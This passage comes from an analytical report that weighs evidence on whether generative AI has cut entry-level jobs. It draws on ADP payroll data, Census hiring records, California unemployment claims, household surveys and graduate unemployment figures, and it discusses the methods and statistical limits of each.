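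ADP's sample has a disproportionate number of finance and technology firms, but this explains little of the remaining gap. A rough calculation that gives each sector in the sample its national share of young workers reduces the gap only from 13 points to about 11. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences between ADP's clients and other employers in the same sectors. Employers outside the sample, perhaps hospitals, universities, government offices, and new or very small firms, may have hired the young office workers whom ADP's clients didn't. In that case, the ADP gap would partly reflect a shift in hiring between employers, and entry-level office jobs nationwide would have fallen by much less than the sample implies.

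The comparison ends in 2024. By mid-2026, the gap between the top and bottom quintiles in the ADP sample had grown from 13 points to about 20. The ACS data used here can't show whether the national gap also grew after 2024, which one would need to know to judge Altman's May 2026 statement.

### What the authors claim, and their ties to ADP

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have been more careful about cause than much of the debate around their study. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision, they wrote that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is behind the changes. A month earlier, in *AI and Labor Market Trends* (2026), his slides for the California Senate, Chandar had summed up the payroll results as "Correlations, not causal". Their reasons include that the gap shrinks when they account for education and that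 exposed and less exposed occupations were already on different paths before ChatGPT. They do think the results are consistent with AI having begun to affect entry-level employment. That is a fair description of the evidence, though results can be consistent with an AI effect without showing that AI caused the changes.

Besides supplying data, ADP belongs to the Stanford lab's corporate affiliate programme, supports the lab financially and sponsors a separate research project there. It may review the paper before publication, but only to prevent the release of confidential information. ADP has promoted the work since the first version came out, when ADP Research praised its "dramatic layers of additional information". A payroll company gains publicity from a striking result but has no obvious stake in whether AI destroys junior jobs. Brynjolfsson also co-founded Workhelix, a company that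 measures businesses' use of AI. The August 2026 revision, however, contains several findings that weaken the original claim.

ADP's payroll records are confidential, so other researchers can't independently redo the matching of job titles or the comparisons within firms, the steps where the August 2026 revision changed the results most. Outsiders can download results by occupation from the dashboard and ask the authors for their code. Independent support has to come from other data. The authors cite a Census Bureau study by Tucker that finds a similar pattern by age and industry in government records.

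## Government records of hiring and job loss

The Stanford findings cover only ADP's clients, so they need checking against wider records. State governments hold such records because employers must report each worker's pay every quarter for unemployment insurance. The US Census Bureau turns these reports into hiring statistics. Lee Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a working paper from the bureau's Center for Economic Studies, uses those statistics to follow early-career workers. The paper was on the bureau's website by 7 May 2026, nineteen days before Altman spoke, and its data end in the second quarter of 2025.

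### Industries instead of occupations

The Census Bureau uses Social Security numbers to link employers' unemployment insurance reports to individual workers, and adds the workers' ages from other government files. It publishes counts of jobs, hires and separations as the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI). Unemployment insurance covered 94.7 percent of employees on nonfarm payrolls in 2021, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the QWI include the start-ups and small firms that are scarce in the ADP sample. They leave out independent contractors and appear after a lag of four to six months.

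The main weakness of these records is that they list a worker's industry but not their occupation. A few states have begun to collect job titles too, according to *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026), but the national files don't include them. Researchers can therefore use the QWI to count young people who work for software companies, whatever their job, but not young programmers.

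Tucker therefore compares cells, each one industry in one state, such as accounting firms in Ohio. A cell's AI exposure has to be calculated from the mix of jobs in its industry. Meng and Chen (2026, revised in November) reanalyze the same statistics in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They average the exposure scores of an industry's occupations, weighted by how many people work in each. Suppose 70 percent of an industry's staff do office jobs that score 0.6 and 30 percent do manual jobs that score 0.1. The industry's score is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, and everyone who works in it gets that score. A security guard at an insurance company counts as exposed, while an accountant at a building firm does not. If AI affects only some occupations, this averaging will make its effect look smaller than it is.

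### The fall after ChatGPT's release

Tucker studied workers aged 22 to 24. In the most exposed quintile of cells, hiring of these workers fell immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed low. Over the next ten quarters, early-career employment in those cells fell by 12 percent after regression adjustments, while it was stable in less exposed industries. Tucker attributes most of the fall to the drop in hiring. Because employment in the comparison group barely changed, nearly all of the 12 percent reflects lost jobs. By contrast, about half of the 19 percent figure from the ADP sample comes from growth in less exposed work.

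Early-career earnings also grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries. Meng and Chen found a similar gap among young people who had just started a job and kept it for at least a full quarter. Between the year before ChatGPT and the period from 2023 to 2025, these new hires' average earnings rose by about 1 percent in exposed industries and 5 percent elsewhere. The QWI don't record hours, so shorter hours could account for some of the difference.

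A handful of sectors dominate the most exposed quintile, so the whole result could reflect trouble in, say, technology and finance. Tucker found the same association between exposure and lower early-career employment within most sectors. Meng and Chen, however, shuffled the exposure labels among industries 999 times and recalculated how far young workers had fallen behind older ones. Shuffling across the whole economy almost never produced a gap as large as the real one, but shuffling only within broad sectors did so about one time in eight. The data therefore don't clearly separate the effect of being an exposed industry from the effect of being in a sector with many exposed industries.

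One way around this is to compare the same industry in different states. Johnston and Makridis did so in a 2026 study, which one of them describes in *The Bottom Rung*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation. Oil and gas companies in Texas, for example, employ more programmers and marketers than those in Oklahoma, so the industry is more exposed to AI in Texas. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, total employment was about 4 percent higher and output about 7 percent higher. This is evidence against broad job losses, but it covers workers of all ages, and an industry can grow while hiring fewer 23-year-olds. *The Bottom Rung* also cites the Stanford findings on young workers and ends with less confidence that all is well.

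### Why the hiring rate recovered

By early 2025 the hiring rate for early-career workers in the most exposed cells had largely recovered, although their employment had not. The hiring rate is the number of hires divided by the number employed. Because employment had shrunk, the rate could recover with fewer hires than before.

A hypothetical industry has 1,000 young workers. Each quarter a fifth of them leave or grow too old for the group, and employers hire 200 replacements. Employers then cut hiring to 170 a quarter and keep it there.

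| | Employed at start of quarter | Hires | Departures | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 20.0% |
| First quarter of the cut | 1,000 | 170 | 200 | 17.0% |
| Fifth quarter | 911 | 170 | 182 | 18.7% |
| Eleventh quarter | 866 | 170 | 173 | 19.6% |
| Eventually | 850 | 170 | 170 | 20.0% |

The hiring rate returns to 20 percent even though employers never increase their hiring. Employment stops falling only because fewer people are left to leave. Graduates looking for work still have 30 fewer openings each quarter than before.

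Meng and Chen recalculated Tucker's measures for the year to early 2025 and compared them with the year before ChatGPT. Relative to other industries, the number of early-career hires in the most exposed industries fell 18 percent, but the hiring rate fell only 6 percent. The rate at which young workers left hardly changed.

However, the share of the employment decline due to weak hiring depends on which hires one counts. Tucker's measure counts people who are still employed at the end of the quarter in which they started. Someone who starts in January and leaves in March doesn't appear in it as a hire or a separation. Measured this way, weak hiring accounts for about three fifths of the net loss from hires and separations among young workers in exposed industries, relative to older workers and other industries. If one counts all hires and separations, including those short jobs, hiring accounts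 for about a fifth, with a wide margin of error. The net loss is the same either way. One can safely conclude that too few young people joined and stayed to replace those who left, but not that separations played no part.

### Older workers and the pandemic

Tucker also compared young workers with older ones in the same industries. The method, called a triple difference, takes the gap between exposed and other industries for young workers and subtracts the same gap for older workers. Meng and Chen's version covers the 21 states with the longest records, from the year before ChatGPT's release to the fourth quarter of 2025. The changes in employment are in log points.

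| Age | Most exposed industries | Other industries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 to 24 | −14.3 | +8.2 | −22.5 |
| 35 to 44 | +2.3 | +6.9 | −4.7 |

The triple difference is −22.5 − (−4.7) = −17.8 log points, or about 16 percent. Older workers' employment in exposed industries held steady, while early-career employment there fell by about 13 percent. In the national data, employment of workers aged 25 to 34 had fallen only about 3 percent relative to that of workers aged 35 to 44, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. The ADP sample shows much the same pattern by age, but the national data come from nearly complete records.

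The comparison with older workers also has a problem, because Tucker found some evidence that employment, hiring and separations had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic, more than two years before ChatGPT. The paper suggests the growth of remote work and rising education among workers in exposed occupations as possible reasons. But hires that added to a firm's early-career workforce and hires that replaced people who had left both dropped abruptly, relative to those of older workers, when ChatGPT was released in late 2022, which a slow drift since 2020 would not explain.

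But AI doesn't easily explain the suddenness either. Few employers could have handed junior work to a chatbot within weeks of its release, and the Stanford researchers attributed most of the losses before 2024 to other causes. Managers might have stopped hiring because they expected AI to take over the work, or something else might have changed in the same months. Tucker estimates that interest-rate policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, and Meng and Chen found similar gaps between young and older workers after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09.

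### What wider coverage adds to the ADP findings

The ADP payroll findings did not show whether other employers had hired the young people whom ADP's clients did not. The QWI data used by Meng and Chen partly rule this out because they include private firms of every age and size. If new or very small companies in the most exposed fifth of industries had hired those young people, the kept-pace gap for early-career workers in those industries would have closed, but it was about 19 percent by the fourth quarter of 2025. The gap matches the Stanford headline figure partly by coincidence, because the ages, dates and exposed groups differ.

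Young people may still have found office jobs in other industries. A graduate who becomes an accountant at a hospital instead of an accounting firm does equally exposed work but falls outside the exposed group in the QWI. There is some reason to suspect such a shift, because exposed early-career jobs grew in education, health and public administration in the American Community Survey. Meng and Chen also exclude government employers. The number of entry-level office jobs may therefore have fallen by less than the industry figures suggest.

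The QWI also don't record which firms use AI. A law firm that drafts every contract with a chatbot gets the same score as one that bans chatbots, so the data can't show whether the firms that adopted AI are the ones that stopped hiring.

### Unemployment claims in California

Unemployment insurance claims also record layoffs, because people who lose their jobs apply for benefits. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses these claims to look for layoffs in occupations exposed to AI. It came out in June, after Altman spoke, but its data run through May 2026, so they cover the period he was talking about.

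California's unemployment claims include each applicant's occupation, which the QWI lack. Applicants choose their last job from a menu, and the researchers assign that job an AI exposure score. The researchers then count each month's new claims separately for people whose jobs score in the top quarter and those whose jobs score in the bottom quarter.

Statewide, the researchers found no surge in claims from exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. Highly exposed workers filed 30.3 percent of claims in 2023 to 2025, compared with 27.8 percent in 2017 to 2019, an increase the researchers do not consider statistically significant. Later figures also show no surge. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), which updates the study monthly, reports that claims from highly exposed occupations averaged about 49,800 a month in the three months to October 2026,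 1.3 percent fewer than in the three months to September.

Hyman and colleagues tested whether unemployment claims would reveal AI layoffs by examining six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs. Workers at these companies had been filing about 100 claims a week, and the number jumped in the week of the layoffs. About 58 percent of those laid off filed within ten weeks. The method can evidently detect a large layoff, but it may miss companies that cut a few jobs at a time.

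College graduates were an exception to the statewide result. Among people with a bachelor's degree in highly exposed occupations, monthly claims rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries also filed more claims, and the increases lasted.

The peak came only eight months after ChatGPT's release, when technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring, so AI is not an obvious explanation for it. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on the claims that persisted into 2026, which the pandemic explains less easily. But these are counts of claims, not rates, so they would also rise if more graduates worked in exposed occupations. In their technical appendix, Hyman and colleagues report that claims from exposed and less exposed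 graduates were already diverging before ChatGPT's release. They consider the Bay Area's divergence from the rest of California stronger evidence because it has no such earlier trend. But even in the Bay Area, the average exposure of people filing claims had begun to rise several months before the release. The researchers have only one total per group per month, so they can't put a margin of error on any of these comparisons.

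Hyman and colleagues conclude that companies' lower headcounts reflect layoffs as well as slower hiring. That may be true of graduates in general, but their evidence doesn't establish it for entry-level workers. The tracker's charts leave out claimants aged 16 to 25 because their numbers are too small and erratic, and claims from highly exposed workers aged 25 to 35 moved much like those from older workers. In the ADP sample, young workers in exposed jobs had become less likely to leave their employers. Companies may have laid off some experienced graduates and also hired fewer beginners, which would fit both sets of records.

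The absence of a statewide surge in unemployment claims supports Altman's statement if he meant layoffs. It is much weaker evidence about entry-level jobs, because many young workers haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits, and graduates who never get a first job can't file a claim for losing one.

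## Household surveys of employment in exposed occupations

A household survey can reach the graduates whom unemployment claims miss. For the Current Population Survey (CPS), the Census Bureau interviews about 60,000 households a month to find out whether each adult is working, looking for work or doing neither. The CPS records each person's age, education and occupation, and researchers get the data within weeks. It also covers public employers, the self-employed and firms of every size, but its sample is small.

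### Workers of all ages

CPS studies of workers of all ages have mostly found little sign of an effect from AI. The best known is *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025), which the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, published in August 2025. *AI and Jobs* ranks occupations by a 2021 score of exposure to AI, based on a survey that asked about 2,000 online gig workers how closely various uses of AI relate to the abilities that jobs require. Between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed quintile and by 0.94 points in the least exposed.

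Displaced workers might not be counted as unemployed, so Eckhardt and Goldschlag also looked at people who left the labour force or moved to less exposed occupations. Exits from the most exposed occupations had been roughly flat since 2022, and moves into less exposed work were well below their 2018 level. Among young workers and recent graduates, unemployment rose gradually in both exposed and less exposed occupations.

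These results depend somewhat on the exposure score. When Eckhardt and Goldschlag used GPT-4's version of the Eloundou task ratings, unemployment rose by about 0.2 points more in the most exposed occupations than in other occupations between 2022–23 and 2024–25. With another score produced by a language model, the difference was 0.3 points. Eckhardt and Goldschlag considered both differences very small.

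The results depend more on when the data end. *What is really happening to jobs?*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research in the second half of 2026, repeats the main calculation with data into 2026. The rise since 2022 is now 0.77 points for the most exposed quintile and 0.85 for the least exposed. The most exposed workers are still doing no worse by this measure, but their advantage shrank from 0.64 points to 0.08 in about a year, so the 2025 figures are no longer a good guide.

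Other researchers have compared employment instead of unemployment. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has tracked employment in exposed occupations since October 2025 and found no clear relative decline. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison from the first quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026. Employment grew by 1.3 log points more in the exposed occupations than in the comparison group, with an uncertainty range from 5.0 points less growth to 7.6 points more.

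Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote the ADP study, had reached a similar conclusion in June 2025 using CPS data up to early that year. He told the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People Just Got Stronger*, that he had seen no major disruption in the most exposed jobs across the whole economy. Meng and Chen compared the most and least exposed quarters of occupations over the period Chandar studied. Employment grew by 0.6 log points more in the most exposed quarter, again with a margin of several points either way.

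Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a similar study in March 2026. They measured exposure by combining the Eloundou task ratings with records of how people use Claude. Their measure gives full weight to automation, half weight to augmentation, and no weight to tasks that a language model can't speed up. They found a small and statistically insignificant difference in unemployment between exposed and unexposed workers.

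In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (July 2026), Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo combined the Eloundou ratings with a measure of adoption based on how often job advertisements ask for AI skills. Their data run to mid-2026. Workers with high exposure in high-adoption jobs are still less likely to be unemployed than others, but their unemployment rate has risen more since language models arrived. They haven't become noticeably more likely to lose their jobs, but those who are unemployed take longer to find work than before, and those in work change employers less often.

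Ahn and Carollo estimate that the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that would remain without a boom or a slump, has risen by about 0.2 percentage points as a result, "albeit with considerable uncertainty". They also see recent signs of recovery in job-finding and job-switching among the workers most affected. The group they study probably includes many people in technology, which was already shrinking its workforce when ChatGPT came out, although part of the analysis controls for industry.

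### Young workers entering exposed occupations

Studies that separate young workers from older ones find clearer changes. In January 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, by Atkinson and Yamco. They used the Eloundou ratings to divide occupations into three groups with equal employment, and compared people aged 20 to 24 with people aged 25 to 55. The share of the younger group working in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025. Other groups' employment rose or stayed roughly level.

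The CPS interviews the same people for several months, so Atkinson and Yamco could examine how the drop came about. Young workers in exposed occupations had not become more likely to move from a job into unemployment. Those already unemployed found work less often than in 2022, but so did every other group. The difference was among young people coming from outside the workforce, many of them probably students finishing their courses. The rate at which they went straight into the most exposed jobs, without first being unemployed, fell by more than three percentage points after November 2023, while the rate for the least exposed jobs held steady.

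Massenkoff and McCrory's results for early-career workers are similar. According to State of AI, a website that summarises AI research, the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started exposed jobs fell by about half a percentage point, or 14 percent, after ChatGPT's release, with no similar fall among workers over 25. This is weak evidence by itself because, according to Digital Applied (2026), a guide for businesses, the two researchers call the decline only marginally significant.

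*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026), revised in November 2026 with data through June, has the newest and most detailed results. It introduces an exposure score that changes as AI improves. A language model split the tasks in O*NET into 99,157 smaller steps. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then rated each step at four stages: before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models, and agents that work on their own. They rated how much time AI could save, whether it could finish the step alone, and whether a person would still have an advantage. The results depend on how far an occupation's score rose between the first stage and the last.

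Dominski and colleagues compared employment in the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026, adjusting for the age, education, sex, race and region of each occupation's workers. For each additional standard deviation of the rise in exposure, the number of workers under 30 fell by 8.2 log points, or about 8 percent, with a margin of error of about 4 points. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average office support occupation and an average computer occupation. Estimates for workers aged 30 to 49 and 50 to 64 were close to zero. The same test on years before ChatGPT found no significant decline among workers under 30, so the later decline is less likely to be the continuation of an older trend.

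The size of the decline depends on the statistical model. The most and least exposed quarters of occupations are about 2.6 standard deviations apart, so the estimate implies a gap of about 21 log points between them. In the unadjusted figures, the number of workers under 30 fell by 9.3 log points in the most exposed quarter and rose by 3.0 log points in the least exposed. The number in the most exposed quarter was therefore about 12 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed quarter.

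Computer and mathematical occupations, which include programmers, had the largest rise in exposure but account for only 2 percent of the estimated decline, compared with 42 percent for office and administrative support. Customer service representatives account for 35 percent of the decline in young workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations. About two fifths of the estimate comes from occupations such as nursing, where exposure rose little and the number of young workers held up or increased.

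Workers under 30 without a bachelor's degree account for most of the decline. Their number fell by 9.8 log points per standard deviation. The estimate for young graduates is a fall of 2.9 points, but its margin of error runs from a fall of nearly 10 to a rise of about 4. So the clearest evidence in the CPS of a decline concerns young people in call centres and clerical offices, while most warnings about entry-level white-collar jobs are about graduates in technology, finance and law. Similarly, in ADP's records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a wider gap between more and less exposed young workers in occupations where few people have degrees than in those where most do.

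Much of the decline is also recent. Dominski and colleagues estimate a fall of 3.2 log points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for the three years ending in the last quarter of 2025, and a fall of 8.2 log points for the three years ending one quarter later. The number of young call-centre workers is unlikely to have changed that much in three months, so some of the jump is probably noise. Dominski and colleagues acknowledge that two quarters of data can't separate the effect of AI agents from anything else that happened in early 2026.

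### How the results fit together

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they cover different ages and measure different outcomes.

| Study | Ages | Exposure measure | Period | Result in exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | All | Ability score from 2021 | 2022 to early 2025 | Unemployment up 0.30 points, against 0.94 in the least exposed |
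| Budget Lab comparison, re-estimated by Meng and Chen | 18–64 | Use of Claude | Early 2022 to early 2026 | Employment up 1.3 log points relative to others, not significant |
| Chandar comparison, re-estimated by Meng and Chen | 18–64 | GPT-4 task ratings | Late 2022 to early 2025 | Employment up 0.6 log points relative to others, not significant |
| Ahn and Carollo | All | Task ratings and AI skills in job advertisements | To mid-2026 | Larger falls in job-finding and job-switching |
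| Atkinson and Yamco | 20–24 | Task ratings | November 2022 to September 2025 | Share of age group down from 16.4% to 15.5% |
| Anthropic | 22–25 | Use of Claude | After ChatGPT's release | Rate of starting exposed jobs down 14%, marginally significant |
| Dominski and colleagues | Under 30 | Rise in AI capability score | Early 2023 to early 2026 | Workers down about 8% per standard deviation |

As in the ADP sample, a decline among young workers can be too small to detect in a total for all ages. Workers under 30 are about a quarter of employment, so an 8 percent fall among them lowers the total by about 2 percent. Dominski and colleagues found a fall close to this size for all workers, 1.9 log points per standard deviation. Their margin of error was nearly 3 points, so the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

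The unemployment rate may not show the decline either, because the CPS classifies unemployed people by their last job, not the job they want. Atkinson and Yamco give the example of a computer science graduate who never finds work as a programmer. If that graduate last worked in a shop, the survey counts them as an unemployed shop worker. A hiring freeze in exposed occupations can therefore raise unemployment in less exposed ones, which would make a comparison like Eckhardt and Goldschlag's look too reassuring. The number of under-30s in the more exposed occupations fell while unemployment among them hardly changed, as one would expect if fewer were entering those occupations.

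People who stop looking for work also drop out of the unemployment rate. In EIG's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* (2026), Adam Ozimek and Nathan Goldschlag criticise the debate about young graduates for relying on that rate alone and ignoring how many are working or looking for work.

Even when people lose their jobs to AI, few of them are unemployed at any one time. Meng and Chen assume that jobs disappear at a constant pace after November 2022, that a quarter of the losses lead to unemployment, and that 45 percent of unemployed people find work or stop looking each month. On those assumptions, for every 100 jobs lost so far, the survey would count fewer than three extra unemployed people in an average month. A small and insignificant rise in unemployment, such as the one Massenkoff and McCrory found, could therefore accompany a substantial loss of jobs.

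The results on graduates are harder to reconcile. Dominski and colleagues found that the unemployment rate of graduates of all ages rose by about half a percentage point per standard deviation of exposure, which they attribute to more graduates losing or leaving jobs. But unemployment also rises when people take longer to find their next job, and Ahn and Carollo found longer searches without a comparable increase in job losses. The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 in exposed occupations also grew. Employers may be choosing experienced graduates over beginners and taking longer to hire anyone.

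### Why the survey is imprecise for early-career workers

The CPS sample is large enough to estimate the national unemployment rate, but the Census Bureau didn't design it to count young people in particular occupations. Among people aged 22 to 25, the survey includes 23 to 48 software developers, 30 to 63 customer service representatives, and 17 to 41 home health aides each month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that estimated employment in such groups often changes by 20 percent or more from month to month.

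If the survey includes about 35 young developers in an average month, chance alone will typically move that number by about six (the square root of 35), or 17 percent. The usual margin of error is twice as large, about a third in either direction.

Atkinson and Yamco average twelve months of data to reduce this noise. The gain is limited because the Census Bureau interviews the same households repeatedly, for four months in a row and then, after an eight-month break, for four more. A year of interviews therefore covers only about 3.4 times as many different households as a single month, or around 120 young developers. Comparing two such years, a few years apart, leaves a margin of error of about 25 percent. The CPS might therefore miss the fall of nearly 20 percent in young developers' employment that the ADP study found, even if it is real. In addition, nobody carried out the survey in October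 2025 because of the federal government shutdown.

Combining all exposed occupations or widening the age range makes the estimate more precise, but the group it covers is less relevant to entry-level jobs. Including everyone under 30 helped Dominski and colleagues get a margin of 4 points per standard deviation, but many people aged 28 or 29 have been working for years and no longer hold entry-level jobs. If the true decline is largest among 22- to 25-year-olds, as the ADP records suggest, an average over all workers under 30 would understate the decline in that younger group.

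### What the null results rule out

Meng and Chen asked how large a fall in exposed employment the null results can rule out. They used the time AI saves as a benchmark, because employers who get the same work done in fewer hours could in principle cut jobs by the same proportion.

In a national survey, workers reported using generative AI for between 4.1 and 6.3 percent of their working hours from late 2024 to mid-2026, and said it saved them between 1.4 and 2.2 percent of their working hours. An hour of AI use therefore saves about 0.36 hours, or a little over 20 minutes. As a benchmark, if employers turned all of the saved time into job cuts, which Meng and Chen call full conversion, employment would fall by about 0.36 percent for every 1 percent of working hours spent using AI.

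The next step is to find the largest response that the employment data allow. In the re-estimate of the Budget Lab comparison, the worst case within the margin of error is a relative fall of 5.0 log points in exposed occupations. Meng and Chen's figures imply that AI takes up roughly 12.8 percentage points more of working time in the exposed group than in the comparison group. Ignoring some refinements in their method, the two calculations are:

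fall under full conversion = 0.36 × 12.8 = 4.6 percent

largest response the data allow = 5.0 / 12.8 = 0.39

If all the working time saved by AI had become lower employment, employment in exposed occupations would have fallen by about 4.6 percent relative to other occupations. The CPS data can't rule this out, because they are consistent with a relative fall of up to 5.0 percent. They also don't show that it happened. The best single estimate is that employment grew slightly faster in exposed occupations than in others, which would mean that none of the saved time became relative job losses.

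The upper bound is close to the benchmark, and small changes in method bring them closer. When Meng and Chen remove earlier trends, the upper bound falls to between 0.37 and 0.39, depending on when the trend begins. One of these variants at first excluded full conversion, when they calculated the margin of error from 499 random resamples of the data, but it no longer did with almost two million. Chandar's comparison, which covers a shorter period, has an upper bound of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

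The calculation needs several assumptions, and the least certain is how AI use varies between occupations. Meng and Chen know the hours for the whole workforce and assume that an occupation with twice the exposure score uses AI for twice as much of its time. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, reported AI use rises with exposure only about a quarter as steeply as they assume, though the margin of error is wide and individual occupations may differ. If the flatter pattern were right, full conversion would have reduced employment in exposed occupations by only about 1 percent relative to other occupations, and the survey would have almost no chance of detecting so small a change.

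They also assume that each hour of AI use saves the same amount of time everywhere, and that employment responds equally in every occupation. The workers who reported their AI use must resemble those in the CPS. The comparison also requires that no other cause made employment in the two groups diverge, and that displaced workers did not move from one group to the other. Workers may also misjudge how much time they save. Meng and Chen made several choices after seeing the results, including which occupations to include, and they list these choices in an appendix.

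Despite these uncertainties, the null results rule out some outcomes. If AI had already removed a tenth of exposed jobs at all ages while other employment held steady, the fall in exposed jobs relative to other jobs would be about twice the largest fall consistent with the Budget Lab comparison. On that evidence, AI had not caused a general collapse of office employment by early 2026, and Altman was right if that is what he meant.

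The results are much weaker evidence about entry-level jobs, because the comparisons cover workers of all ages. Suppose employers had turned all the working time that AI saves, about 2 percent, into job cuts, and the whole loss had fallen on people aged 20 to 24. That group is about 9 percent of the labour force, so it would have lost more than a fifth of its jobs, yet the comparisons for all ages could still have produced a null result.

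## Unemployment among recent graduates

If AI has mainly hurt newcomers, the damage should be easiest to see among new college graduates. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026), economists at the University of California, Los Angeles, looked for it in CPS data through August 2026. Their figures include the class that was graduating when Altman spoke, but Fairlie and Wu published them in September, more than three months after his interview.

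### The summer of 2026

Fairlie and Wu studied people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree is a bachelor's and who are no longer enrolled in school. They focused on June, July and August, when new graduates start looking for work. In earlier years, this group's unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year. Comparing June 2026 with March 2026 would therefore show a jump even if nothing unusual had happened, so they compared summers with earlier summers.

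The unemployment rate among recent graduates was 6.3 percent in the summer of 2022 (the last before ChatGPT), 7.8 percent in 2024 and 7.3 percent in 2026, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). In 2026 it rose in June and then began to fall, as it usually does. The rate was lower in 2026 than in 2024, although Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that the graduates of 2026 might face the highest unemployment in years.

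Fairlie and Wu also compared recent graduates with people of the same age without degrees, who face similar difficulties as newcomers to the job market, and with graduates aged 30 to 49, who have the same level of education. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise by a statistically significant amount relative to either group. However, AI may have hurt non-graduates too, and the comparison with them would not detect an effect that was equal in both groups. Dominski and colleagues found the clearest employment losses among young people without degrees.

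The researchers also tested whether unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations with more AI exposure or in those that people can do from home. TechSpot reports that they found some evidence of a link with remote work but no statistically significant difference by AI exposure. This test can easily miss graduates who have never had a job, because the CPS classifies unemployed people by the occupation of their last job.

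The official unemployment rate generally counts only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks. Fairlie and Wu therefore added the "sidelined unemployed", graduates who say they want a job but aren't searching. Some of these graduates are moving house or haven't begun to apply. Including the whole group raises the rate by nearly two percentage points, but the wider measure shows no statistically significant increase in summer 2026 either.

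These are null results from a small sample. Suppose the survey reached roughly 1,500 such graduates in the labour force each summer. The margin of error would be about 1.3 points for a single summer's rate and about 1.8 points for the change between two summers. The measured increase of 1.0 point between 2022 and 2026 could then reflect a true change anywhere from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 2.8 points. A sudden doubling of graduate unemployment would have shown up clearly, but an increase of one or two points might not.

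The choice of comparison years matters as much as the sample size. Fairlie and Wu argue that 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect on graduates to be detectable. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has similarly said that until December 2025 AI wasn't good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. If they are right, the earlier summers are a fair baseline. But if AI had begun to reduce hiring by 2024, which is consistent with the ADP records, comparing 2026 with 2024 or 2025 would understate the effect, because those years already include some of it. Using only 2022 as the baseline avoids that problem, but the job market was then still recovering from the pandemic. Fairlie and Wu acknowledge the difficulty and call their analysis descriptive rather than strong evidence about cause.

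### The New York Fed's figures

The most widely quoted statistics on graduates come from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which updates them every quarter and has data going back to 1990. It defines recent graduates as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Their unemployment rate was 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a report on the local news site FingerLakes1.

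This rate is lower than Fairlie and Wu's partly because it also includes people aged 26 and 27, who have had longer to find work, and people with postgraduate degrees. Jacqueline Kline, one of the graduates in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), is 25, has a new master's degree in communications and had applied for more than 500 entry-level jobs since December. She counts as a recent graduate under the New York Fed's definition but not under Fairlie and Wu's, because she has a master's.

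Both sources show that unemployment among recent graduates did not rise suddenly in 2026. The New York Fed put the rate at 5.3 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and about 5.7 percent in the fourth. Quartz (2026) reported that it was still 5.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter it had fallen to 5.2 percent, almost the same as a year earlier.

The unemployment rate among recent graduates rose from 3.6 percent in March 2019 to 5.6 percent in March 2026. According to SIEPR, the early 2026 rate was 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before, which puts the early 2023 rate at about 4.0 percent. Most of the increase since 2019 therefore came after ChatGPT's release. SIEPR's economists think AI may be partly responsible, but hiring also slowed across the economy in the same years.

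The New York Fed also publishes an underemployment rate, the share of recent graduates working in jobs that typically don't require a degree. It classifies jobs using a questionnaire about education and training in the O*NET database. Underemployment was 42.5 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025, its highest level since 2020, then 41.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 42.5 percent again in the third. Unemployment fell during 2026 but underemployment did not, so some graduates may have stopped looking for jobs that require a degree and taken ones that don't.

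About two in five recent graduates are underemployed, but AI can't be the main reason, because the rate was already at least this high in 2020. The New York Fed cautions that these graduates' jobs aren't necessarily low-paid or unskilled, and some graduates use them to gain experience before moving on. Underemployment also has little to do with AI exposure. A graduate who answers customers' questions by chat may be underemployed in a highly exposed job, while a nurse has a graduate job with low exposure.

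### The argument over one chart

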